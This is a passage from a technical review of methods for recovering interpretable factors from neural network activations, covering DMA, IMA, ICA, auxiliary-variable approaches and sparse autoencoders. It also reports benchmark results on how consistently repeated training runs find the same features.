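Leemann and colleagues first tested DMA and IMA on two artificial data sets. FourBars shows three bars that change between black and white and a fourth that moves up and down. These factors affect different pixels but always with equal strength, so DMA should work and IMA should fail. ColorBar shows a single bar that varies in colour, width and vertical position, so IMA should work and DMA should fail. For both data sets they calculated a faithful encoder exactly and scrambled its output with a random matrix. DMA recovered the factors of FourBars perfectly and IMA did not, while only IMA succeeded on ColorBar. These results confirm the predictions, but a trained network won't meet the conditions exactly.

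They then trained four kinds of VAE on Shapes3D, each with three different pairs of correlated factors, and applied all four methods to the activations. They measured DCI on images without the correlation. For a β-VAE trained with correlated floor and background colours, DMA raised the score by 29%, from 0.497 to 0.641. The score covers all six factors, most of which the β-VAE had already separated reasonably well. For the two correlated colours alone, it rose from 0.58 to 0.87.

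That was the largest gain of the twelve. The median gain was 8%. For a FactorVAE with correlated orientation and background, the gain was only 2%, well within the variation between seeds. For a FactorVAE with correlated orientation and size, DMA lowered the score from 0.712 to 0.556, and the other three methods lowered it too. PCA worsened the score in all twelve cases, by 5% to 75%, and ICA improved it in two.

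Results were weaker on MPI3D, a set of photographs of a robot arm. IMA improved the β-VAE's scores, in one case from 0.277 to 0.349, but every method lowered those of the β-TCVAE. The β-VAE reconstructed the background well but blurred the arm and the object it held, so its activations may have lacked information about them, and no choice of directions can recover a factor that is missing from the activations.

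The next test used a classifier, which is closer to the networks people usually want to explain. It sorted Shapes3D images into eight classes defined by object colour, wall colour, shape and orientation. The table gives the DCI scores for different strengths of correlation between two factors. The number s is roughly the typical distance between the two factors on a scale from 0 to 1, so a smaller s means a stronger correlation.

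| | No correlation | s = 0.2 | s = 0.15 | s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual neurons | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.244 | 0.238 |
| PCA | 0.343 | 0.373 | 0.376 | 0.238 |
| ICA | **0.652** | 0.311 | 0.309 | 0.409 |
| IMA | 0.266 | 0.333 | 0.302 | 0.295 |
| DMA | 0.369 | **0.392** | **0.411** | **0.435** |

Training a classifier pushes the activations of different classes into separate clusters. This makes the distribution of activations far from normal, which suits ICA, and ICA scored much higher than the other methods when the factors were uncorrelated. When the factors were correlated, ICA's score fell by half and DMA did best. ICA partly recovered at s = 0.1, probably because two factors that almost always agree behave like a single one. Even where DMA did best, it scored only around 0.4, so it is the better choice for correlated factors but still unreliable.

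IMA covers more generating processes than DMA, yet it usually did worse. Noise may partly explain this. When Leemann and colleagues added noise to the derivatives of an artificial data set that both methods could solve, both scores fell, and IMA's were consistently a little lower.

### A classifier of real birds

The last experiment used a ResNet50 trained to recognise 200 species of birds from photographs. The layer under study had 512 neurons, and each method extracted up to 30 directions. The DCI score could not be computed because the true factors were unknown, but the data set includes 312 annotated attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. For each direction, Leemann and colleagues ranked the species by the direction's average strength in their photographs, found the attribute that gave the most similar ranking, and recorded the rank correlation.

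One of DMA's directions had white birds at one end and black birds at the other. Over all 30 directions, the average correlation was 0.559 for DMA, 0.535 for IMA, 0.440 for PCA and 0.390 for ICA. PCA's first direction was the best of any method, with 0.789 against 0.701 for DMA, but its later ones were much worse, possibly because each has to be perpendicular to those before it. ConceptSHAP, an earlier method without any guarantee, reached 0.545, only slightly below DMA.

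These correlations are weaker evidence than they may seem. With 312 attributes to choose from, even a random direction will agree fairly well with one of them, and Leemann and colleagues found that PCA and ICA did not do much better than random directions. A high correlation shows that a direction resembles an attribute people annotated, but not that it was one of the factors behind the photographs.

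### Auxiliary variables

Extra information about the data can replace some of these assumptions without anyone annotating the factors. One kind is an auxiliary variable recorded with each example, such as the time or class of a photograph. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, recover factors by training a model to distinguish real examples from ones whose auxiliary variable has been shuffled. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, apply the idea to VAEs. They assume that the factors are independent once the auxiliary variable is known and their distributions change with it.

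The bright square shows why this helps. Suppose its pictures come in two groups. Size and brightness are normal with variance 1 in both groups, except that size has variance 4 in the second. The rotated factors w₁ and w₂ are independent in the first group, but their covariance in the second is ½(1 − 4) = −1.5, so they are no longer a valid alternative to size and brightness. If the groups differed only in their means, the covariance would be 0 in both and the rotated factors would still be valid. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that, for normal factors in general, differences in means alone do not rule out such rotations.

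Their theorem allows the factors to affect the data nonlinearly but requires more groups. With n normal factors whose means and variances both change, it requires 2n + 1 groups with sufficiently different parameters, or five groups for two factors. They tested the method on artificial data with five factors and 40 groups of 1,000 samples. The recovered factors had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, while an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE all failed. After publication they found an error in their proof for discrete data and withdrew that part of the result, although their experiments suggest that recovery is possible there too.

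### Pairs of examples

Pairs of examples that differ in only a few factors, as neighbouring video frames often do, are another kind of extra information. If only the square's size increases by 1, w₁ rises by 0.71 and w₂ falls by 0.71. Someone who knows that a single factor changed can therefore reject w₁ and w₂ as the factors, because both changed.

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) proves that the factors can be recovered from pairs of examples if we know how many factors changed within each pair, even if we don't know which. The changes must be varied enough. If size and brightness always changed together, they could not be separated using these pairs. The earlier guarantees in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) required annotations of how the examples were related.

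In practice even the number of changed factors is usually unknown, so Locatello and colleagues estimate it. Their modified β-VAE encodes both images in a pair and measures how much each unit differs between them. It treats units that differ by less than the midpoint between the largest and smallest differences as unchanged, and replaces their two values with an average. On five data sets the resulting models were consistently more disentangled than unsupervised ones, and they did better when fewer factors changed. Reconstruction error on the pairs also worked well enough to choose between models.

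Incomplete information about which factors changed can make a method's results worse. Locatello and colleagues gave an older method information about one changed factor but let others change as well, and its results got worse because it treated all the others as fixed.

Pairs also help when factors are correlated. Träuble and colleagues could undo much of the entanglement either by training on pairs or by correcting a trained model with a small number of annotations. For an existing network, the correction is more practical because it doesn't require retraining.

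### Consistent activations and correct factors

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of identifiability. A representation is statistically identifiable if every successful training run produces the same one, up to some simple transformation such as a rotation. It is structurally identifiable if it also matches the factors behind the data. If every run produced the same mixture of two factors, such as size and brightness, the representation would be statistically but not structurally identifiable.

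One structural result combines ICA with an assumption about distances. Neither the generating process nor the decoder may stretch or compress the distances between examples by more than a limited factor. Sliding a white square sideways across a black background satisfies this, since each small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is. Enlarging the square changes more pixels when it is already large, but this variation is limited if the square's size is limited. If the factors are also independent and not normally distributed, an autoencoder that perfectly reconstructs the data recovers them approximately up to a rotation, which ICA then finds.

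Nelson and colleagues tested this with ordinary autoencoders, which have no penalty designed for disentanglement. They scored how far each unit encodes only one factor. Averaged over four data sets, the score was 0.39 for the autoencoder alone and 0.65 after ICA, compared with 0.59 for a β-VAE and 0.58 for a β-TCVAE. On MPI3D, however, the β-TCVAE scored higher than the autoencoder with ICA, 0.51 to 0.44. These are best-case results, because the team used the true factors to select the settings. The data sets also suit ICA, since the factors in Shapes3D and MPI3D, for instance, are independent by design. When Leemann and colleagues correlated the factors, ICA helped in only two of the twelve cases.

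They also applied ICA to OpenPhenom, a large network for microscope images of cells. Differences between laboratory plates can hide the effect of switching off a gene, so they trained classifiers to detect the effect on some plates and tested them on others. For the gene MTOR, the area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect detection) was 0.663 with the original activations, 0.690 after whitening and 0.705 after ICA. A random rotation of the whitened activations gave 0.679. ICA was best for all six genes, though the gains were small. Its directions seem to be more useful than arbitrary ones, as expected if they were closer to the biological factors, but those factors are not available for comparison.

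Nelson and colleagues cite two other recent results that bear on the premise of linear encoding. In a 2025 paper, Reizinger and colleagues could read concepts linearly from a network trained on real photographs, but did not clearly separate them. A 2021 theorem shows that when classifiers and next-word language models have unlimited data and perfect training, the last layer before the output is the same in every run up to a linear transformation. This makes it reasonable to search for a matrix, but it does not guarantee that the matrix recovers the ground-truth factors.

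### Which assumptions can be checked

The activations give some evidence of whether certain conditions hold. If the variances along two PCA directions are nearly equal, the data hardly determine those directions. The excess kurtosis of ICA's outputs shows whether they are far enough from a normal distribution. With an auxiliary variable, one can compare the variances of the outputs between groups to see whether the groups differ in more than their means.

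If the factors are independent and linearly encoded, ICA should return independent outputs when it has enough data. If the outputs remain dependent, for example because their squares are correlated, one of the assumptions is false. But independent outputs do not confirm that the factors are independent. Height and foot length are correlated, yet their sum and difference would pass the same test.

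The conditions on pixels can also be checked only in part. After DMA has found its best matrix, one can measure how much the rows of the Jacobian still overlap. A large overlap means that the mechanisms are not disjoint or that the network is not a faithful encoder, but it doesn't show which. A small overlap is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the network ignores changes no factor could produce. Checking that would require the Jacobian of the generating process, which is available for rendered scenes but not for photographs.

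Experimenters can test linear encoding for factors they control, for example by turning an object in front of a camera, or changing its colour in a renderer, and checking whether the activation moves along a straight line. This test isn't available for factors nobody has thought of, which are the main reason to use unsupervised methods. Nelson and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that their condition on distances is difficult to test. They rely on indirect evidence that common training techniques push networks towards meeting this condition.

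In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) conclude that structural identifiability cannot be evaluated without knowing the true concepts. They instead measure agreement between training runs, which is possible on any data. Poor agreement shows that training does not reliably recover the true factors, but even runs that agree closely may all have found the same wrong ones.

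## Separating concepts with sparse dictionaries

PCA, ICA, DMA and IMA return at most one factor for each dimension of the activation, which is too few if the network uses superposition. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents "striped", "dark" and "furry" along three directions spread evenly around the plane. All four methods learn a matrix, so each factor is a weighted sum of the two activations, with fixed weights. To isolate "striped", the weight vector would have to be perpendicular to both "dark" and "furry", but the only such vector in the plane is (0, 0). Each factor therefore mixes at least two concepts.

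Sparse dictionary methods recover concepts from the activation with a nonlinear function instead of a matrix. This function relies on the assumption that only a few of the many concepts are present in any one input.

### Two concepts in one neuron

Shi and colleagues consider the smallest possible case, in which a single neuron carries two concepts, "striped" and "dark". Stripes raise its output by 1, and darkness lowers it by 1. Each concept is present in 1% of images, independently of the other. We can read a positive output as "striped" and a negative one as "dark". This fails only when an image is both, which happens once in 10,000 images, because the two effects cancel and the output is 0. The readout therefore accounts for about 99% of the variance of each concept. A linear readout accounts for at most half, however rare the concepts are, because its estimate of "striped" also changes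 when the output is negative.

Large layers have much more room than this. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) calculates how much random directions overlap, measured by the cosine of the angle between them (0 for perpendicular directions, 1 for identical ones). With 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, each direction's largest overlap with any other is about 0.15 on average. Even with ten trillion directions, this average falls below 0.1 once there are 6,000 dimensions.

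### Inside a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders build on decades of work on sparse coding, as Barez and colleagues point out. Classical sparse coding searches for the best few dictionary directions separately for each input, which is generally intractable. A sparse autoencoder instead uses a simple trained encoder to find them in one step.

The encoder computes one number per feature:

u = W(h − b) + c

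Here h is the activation, b and c are learned offsets, and W has one row of weights per feature. A sparsifying function then sets most of these numbers to zero, which gives the strengths α = σ(u). The decoder adds up the dictionary directions φ, each multiplied by its strength:

ĥ = b + α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

In the original version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(α₁ + α₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises total strength, with weight λ. Training usually keeps the directions at length 1, since it could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

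Suppose the dictionary has three directions, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the rows of W are the same directions, and the offsets are zero. For the activation (2, 0), the encoder computes u = (2, −1, −1). The two negative numbers are interference from the overlap between directions. ReLU, the simplest sparsifying function, replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves α = (2, 0, 0). The decoder then returns (2, 0) exactly.

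ReLU needs the penalty to keep small positive interference from accumulating, but the penalty also shrinks the strengths that should be there. In this example, the loss is (2 − α₁)² + λα₁, which is smallest at α₁ = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the autoencoder would report a strength of 1.8. Later variants avoid this problem by controlling the number of active features directly:

- TopK keeps the K largest numbers for each input and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty.
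- BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs. A complicated input can then use more than K features if a simple one uses fewer.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. It passes on any number above the threshold unchanged and sets the others to zero. Its penalty counts active features, whatever their strength.

Matryoshka autoencoders order their features and change the loss so that the first 128, say, must reconstruct the activation without the rest, as must the first 512, and so on. This tends to put general concepts early in the order and specific ones later.

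The dictionaries are large. For example, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 features for activations with 2,304 dimensions. About 160 features were active at a time in its main comparison.

### Why sparsity removes the freedom to rotate

Suppose every activation contains exactly one of the three concepts, at varying strength. The data then lie on three rays in the plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. If the rays are equally populated, the variance is the same in every direction, so PCA's choice of directions is arbitrary.

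A dictionary with its directions on the rays needs one active feature per point. For example, the point (1, 0) has the strengths (1, 0, 0). If the dictionary is turned by 30 degrees, its directions lie at 30, 150 and 270 degrees, and the same point is 1.15 times the first direction plus 0.58 times the third. Both dictionaries reconstruct the point perfectly, so the reconstruction error alone cannot distinguish them. But the turned one needs two active features, and its total strength is 1.73 instead of 1, so the penalty is higher. A TopK autoencoder with K = 1 could use only the direction at 30 degrees, and would lose a quarter of the point's squared length. Every other turn also requires two active features, except for turns by 120 or 240 degrees, which only change the order of the features.

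Rotated factors are active more often than the true ones, so sparsity can distinguish between them for the bright square, where independence could not.

The argument depends on concepts rarely occurring together. If all three are present with equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, exactly as if none were present. More generally, the strengths are only unique if small groups of directions are close to perpendicular. The standard condition, restricted isometry, requires that for every list of strengths z with at most a given number of non-zero entries,

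(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

where D is the matrix of dictionary directions and δ is less than 1. Suppose two different lists, each with k active features, gave the same activation. Their difference would have at most 2k non-zero entries and would produce zero, which violates the condition for 2k. The three rays satisfy it for k = 1, with δ = 0.5.

A dictionary with tens of thousands of features has too many combinations to check, so in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson and colleagues propose checking only those that occur in the data. They also prove that a check is needed, because for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well and still activate different features on the same inputs.

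Nested concepts cause a further problem. Every golden retriever is a dog, so a faithful dictionary would activate both "dog" and "golden retriever" for a photograph of one. A second dictionary could activate just one feature for the same photograph if it had a feature for golden retrievers that included everything they share with other dogs, and another feature for all other dogs. Sparsity favours the second dictionary, although hardly anyone uses the concept "dog except golden retriever".

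### Clusters and non-negative factors for images

Researchers who study image classifiers often use simpler methods related to these dictionaries. ACE, which Ghorbani and colleagues introduced in 2019, cuts the photographs of one class into patches at several scales and runs each patch through the network. It then groups patches with similar activations by k-means clustering and discards groups that come from too few photographs. For the class "police van", one group might contain wheels and another lettering, and people can name each group by looking at its patches. A clustering is an extremely sparse dictionary, because each patch belongs to exactly one group, with no degrees of strength, even if it shows both a wheel and lettering.

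CRAFT, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2023, allows a patch to combine several concepts. It uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of activations A (one row per patch) by a product UV. Each row of V is a concept direction, and each row of U gives the strengths of the concepts in one patch. Because no entry of U or V may be negative, concepts cannot cancel each other out, which tends to give recognisable parts. If a concept still looks mixed, CRAFT takes the patches where that concept is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer.

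Both methods usually extract at most a few dozen concepts from the activations for one class. They are convenient for explaining that class, but they aren't designed to list everything the layer represents.

### Known features that the dictionaries miss

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether good reconstruction of activations from only a few features at a time shows that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. They used artificial activations, drawing 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and making each activation by adding up about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder with exactly 3,200 features, about 20 of them active at a time, to match how the activations were made.

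In the simpler version of the test, every feature was equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka each explained around 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost no features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned direction. TopK recovered 99.9% of the true directions. The activations therefore contained enough information to recover the features, and the other three methods must have failed because of how they were trained or how they enforce sparsity. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active features per input allows fewer alternative solutions.

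The more realistic version gave the features very different frequencies, from about 3 in a million activations to 6 in a hundred. All four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, and almost all of those were among the most frequent.

The percentages in this version are low partly because most of the features were rare. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for about 99%. An autoencoder that found exactly the common ones would describe most of what happens in the data, and TopK may have come close to that. But such an autoencoder could miss a rare but dangerous behaviour that someone was looking for. Rarity also doesn't explain the failures in the simpler version, where all features were equally common and three of the four autoencoders still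 failed.

### How realistic the artificial data are

Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that features in real networks are correlated, while the features in their artificial data were independent. They argue that more realistic data would only be harder. They seem right about correlation, but their data are also much more crowded than other artificial data meant to resemble real activations.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, some of them correlated and many arranged in hierarchies such as animal, dog and golden retriever. Each feature's largest overlap with another averages 0.15, which they estimate is what a billion features would produce in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The same formula gives about 0.37 for the 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions used by Korznikov and colleagues. Their data also had one active feature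 for every 5 dimensions, compared with one for every 23 in SynthSAEBench. These differences give some reason to treat the 7% to 9% as the result of an unusually severe test. But nobody knows how many features Gemma-2-2B has, so the comparison does not settle which data set is closer to real activations.

The problem persisted with less crowding. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four autoencoders on SynthSAEBench. With 100 active features, TopK explained 95% of the variance, and the average similarity between a true direction and the nearest learned one was 0.83. BatchTopK explained 89% of the variance, but its average similarity was 0.49. Matryoshka had the lowest similarity, at 0.38.

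Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, however, found Matryoshka the best of the five kinds of autoencoder they tested, which did not include plain TopK. They treated each learned feature as a detector for the true feature it matched best and computed its F1 score, which combines how often the detector is right when active with the share of occurrences it catches. Matryoshka averaged about 0.88, but this figure covers only the features the autoencoder learned. With 4,096 features of its own, it could not have represented all 16,384 true features separately. The ranking may differ because of the measures or training details, and the disagreement makes comparisons between architectures hard to trust when each team trains them differently.

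Even 0.88 leaves room for improvement, since linear classifiers trained on the same activations with the true answers reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features. Unsupervised training therefore missed some information that a linear classifier could read from the activations. Concepts that occupy curved surfaces can't explain this failure, because every feature was a direction by design.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also show that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without recovering good features. Matching pursuit autoencoders choose features one at a time, picking the one that best fits what is left of the activation. They explained the most variance of the five kinds of autoencoder but recovered features poorly. When the team made the directions more crowded, these autoencoders explained even more variance while their features got worse. Their more flexible encoder had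 apparently learned to use accidental overlaps between directions.

### Dictionaries with random parts

For real activations the true features are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with baselines whose training they deliberately restricted. They trained on text activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). One baseline kept the dictionary directions fixed at random values and trained only the rest. Another trained the directions but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A third kept the encoder's weights random and trained the decoder and the thresholds. If the usual tests measure whether training found the network's features, all three baselines should do much worse than the fully trained autoencoders.

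On the automatic label score, where guessing gives 0.5, trained BatchTopK features averaged 0.90 and the nearly random ones averaged 0.87. With a random encoder, about 30% of features still scored above 0.7. The table gives the other results for BatchTopK, averaged over three seeds. A probe is a classifier that predicts a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from only the one or five most informative features. The editing test replaces the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language.

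| | Explained variance | Probe, one feature | Probe, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Directions near random | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing these tests does not prove that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. They suggest that, among tens of thousands of features, some will match any given concept by chance. They say explicitly that their result is a criticism of the tests and not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

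### What training adds

The main comparison somewhat favors the baselines because it uses the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline does well on all of them. The near-random directions almost match the trained ones on labels and editing, and the fixed directions come closest on probes.

Trained dictionaries are also consistently better at reconstruction, explaining significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons that Korznikov and colleagues made across three layers in two language models. They were significantly better in 21 of the 30 comparisons with one-feature probes and in 20 of the 30 on editing. In the table, fixed random directions leave 43% of the variance unexplained, almost three times as much as trained ones. This baseline had some help from the data, since its directions were drawn to match the covariance of real activations. Directions drawn uniformly left 57%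 unexplained. Probes using five features were wrong 15% of the time with the trained dictionary and 20% with the best baseline.

The most successful baseline is also only partly random, because its cosine similarity limit of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its random start. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular feature of the network, with a typical overlap of about 0.02, but turning 37 degrees towards that feature can raise the overlap to 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a direction has practically no chance of reaching an overlap of 0.8 with an arbitrary feature under this constraint. However, an overlap of 0.6 could be enough for a dictionary feature to respond to roughly the right inputs, especially as the encoder can train freely.

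A tighter constraint, requiring a similarity of 0.95, limits the possible overlap to about 0.31. The editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681 under this constraint, so the test is barely sensitive to how well the directions are placed. But when the directions could not move at all, the score dropped to about 0.55, so the small movement mattered a good deal. Any interpretation of "random" should therefore rest mainly on the fully fixed baselines, which are clearly worse at reconstruction and editing but surprisingly good on one-feature probes.

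### Sharper tests

Some of the gaps are too small for the tests to measure reliably. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated standard tests five times on one unchanged autoencoder, also trained on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. A difference between two single runs was reliable only if it was at least 0.016 on the label score or 0.035 on the one-feature probe. The gap of 0.03 between the label scores is therefore probably real, but a gap of 0.03 between one-feature probes could be noise. A newer version of the probe test uses 113 data sets instead of 5 and can detect differences of 0.004, so it would be a much better way to find out whether trained features beat random ones.

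Chanin also found that two tests should not be used at some common settings, because autoencoders scored worse on them the longer they trained. Both tests remove selected features and measure the effect on classifiers.

Tests on images have separated trained from untrained dictionaries more clearly. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) studied the image networks CLIP and DINOv2. For each annotated attribute of a bird, such as a striped belly, they looked for up to three features that were together active on the photographs with that attribute. They then used an image generator to change one attribute, such as a plain breast to a spotted one, and checked whether the features matched to "spotted" switched on and those matched to "plain" switched off. Trained autoencoders had clearly higher matching scores and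 responded clearly more to the edits than untrained ones, whose response was close to zero.

This is good evidence that training finds something related to human concepts, but it does not directly answer Korznikov and colleagues, because an autoencoder with entirely untrained weights is a weaker baseline than one in which only the directions or the encoder are random. The matching score for untrained autoencoders also rose with dictionary size, which supports the suspicion that large dictionaries match concepts by chance.

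Klotz and colleagues subtracted this chance level and still found a drawback to larger dictionaries. For TopK autoencoders on the bird photographs, the match with annotations mostly improved as the dictionary grew from 128 to 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. A feature in a large dictionary can coincide with "spotted breast" across thousands of photographs but fail to respond when spots are added.

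## Whether repeated runs find the same concepts

A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, which depend on the seed and are unrelated to the network under study. If the network has one true set of features, training should find it from any seed. Nelson and colleagues therefore treat agreement between runs as a minimum requirement, since two runs that return different concepts cannot both have found the complete set, though each may have found a different part of it. This test needs no ground-truth factors, unlike the scores that revealed the role of chance in VAEs.

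### Matching features across runs

Two runs that find identical features will usually store them in a different order, so researchers first have to pair them up. The simplest rule pairs each feature with the most similar one in the other run, measured by the cosine between their directions, but this can give several features the same partner. For example, if run A has features at 35 and 90 degrees in a plane and run B has features at 0 and 60 degrees, both of A's features are closest to B's feature at 60 degrees, with cosines of 0.91 and 0.87. B's feature at 0 degrees is left without a partner.

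Another method is instead to choose the one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity. Pairing 35 with 60 and 90 with 0 gives 0.91 + 0 = 0.91, while pairing 35 with 0 and 90 with 60 gives 0.82 + 0.87 = 1.69, so the second assignment has the higher total. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment without trying them all.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the two rules nearly always agree on which features have a match. The similarity threshold for counting two features as the same matters more. Several studies require a cosine of at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 46 degrees. In hundreds of dimensions, two directions are very unlikely to come even this close by chance.

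### How many features recur

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and its dictionary direction both matched it to the same feature in the other run, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two runs shared 42% of their features with dictionaries of about 32,000 features on Pythia-160M, a small language model, and 30% with dictionaries of 131,000 features on the much larger Llama 3 8B.

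Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia-160M, and about 35% of the features in a typical run still had no match in any of the other eight.

Gerasimov and colleagues found more agreement between runs. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on a middle layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. For each feature in one run, they calculated the fraction of the other 95 runs that contained a match. This reappearance rate averaged about 0.75, but few features were near the average. About 52% were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

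The two results are hard to compare directly because Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder weights to match, and studied different networks and a different kind of activation. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report an average cosine of 0.80 between matched TopK features on language-model activations and argue that high consistency is achievable. However, many features could still match poorly. The average would be 0.80 if three quarters of the features matched at 0.95 and the rest at 0.35.

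The type of autoencoder also affects whether repeated runs find the same concepts. The table shows Gerasimov and colleagues' results for dictionaries of the same size on the same GPT-2 layer. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several limits on the number of active features.

| | Active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with strength penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
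| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.7% |

Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU autoencoders more consistent than TopK ones. In this table, the more stable types explain less variance, so a user has to choose between stability and explained variance. Stability is also a poor guide to correctness. JumpReLU is more stable than TopK in the table, but it recovered far fewer of the known features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data.

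Longer training reduces the unstable share only up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

### What the unstable features respond to

Unstable features are active less often than stable ones. In GPT-2 they were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features. They also mattered less to the network. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some stable features from the reconstruction and, separately, four times as many unstable ones to compensate for their rarity. Removing the stable features did much more damage than removing the unstable ones, which hardly changed the explained variance and only slightly worsened GPT-2's next-word predictions.

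Stable and unstable features also seem to differ in content, judging by labels written by a language model. Typical labels for unstable features were 'the substring "wr" at the start of words' and 'words ending in the substring "-el"', while stable features had labels such as 'the phrase "no longer" and related negated continuations'. Among features with reasonably accurate labels, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. Given only a feature's label, GPT-5 identified its group correctly in 88 of 100 cases.

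A single run can miss a concept that people would recognise, because unmatched features are not always spelling fragments. One of Paulo and Belrose's runs had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its label predicted its activity with a score of 0.865, but its cosine similarity to its assigned partner in the other run was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose picked this example for its high score, and features that recurred in more runs generally had better labels.

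Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, so the stability they found in the trained network does not come from the method alone.

### When the plane recurs but the axes do not

Two runs can have no matching features even though their features span the same part of activation space. Suppose the activations are spread evenly around a circle, as they might be for a concept such as time of day. One run learns directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another learns directions at 60, 180 and 300. Both sets describe every point exactly with at most two active features, and neither is sparser on average. Sparsity therefore doesn't fix the directions as it did in the earlier example with three rays, where turning the dictionary required an extra active feature. The closest directions from the two runs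 are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so none of the features match, but both sets span the same plane.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with artificial data containing 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrestricted directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time. Features from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs, although the runs agreed on the plane itself much more than expected by chance.

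In GPT-2, the main directions of variation among one run's unstable features accounted well for the unstable features of other runs. A linear classifier trained on one run to identify unstable features by their direction worked about equally well on another.

However, the unstable features occupy a fairly large region. Gerasimov and colleagues measured its effective rank, which counts the dimensions a set of directions spreads over and gives less weight to those it barely uses. Of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the effective rank was roughly 500 (about 65%) for unstable features and 620 (81%) for equally large sets of stable ones. The artificial features, by comparison, shared a two-dimensional plane. A random direction would have about 65% of its squared length inside any given 500-dimensional subspace, so some overlap between runs is unavoidable. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that a shared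 subspace may not explain every unstable feature.

Concepts with several dimensions are one likely source of shared subspaces. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama 3.1 8B arranges the days of the week in a cycle and colours on a curved surface organised by hue and lightness. Moving an activation gradually from one value to the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's predictions smoothly, which suggests that the model uses these arrangements.

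A dictionary can represent a curved concept in two ways, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture and tiling. In capture, a small, fixed group of features spans the space that contains the curve, and all of them are active at varying strengths. In tiling, each feature covers one stretch of the curve, so if the concept is the day of the week, different features are active for Monday and Friday. The dictionaries they trained on Llama mixed the two and used many more features than the concepts have dimensions. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the last digit and others to the decade. Another run could divide the years differently and describe them equally well, so Bhalla and colleagues consider disagreement between runs unsurprising.

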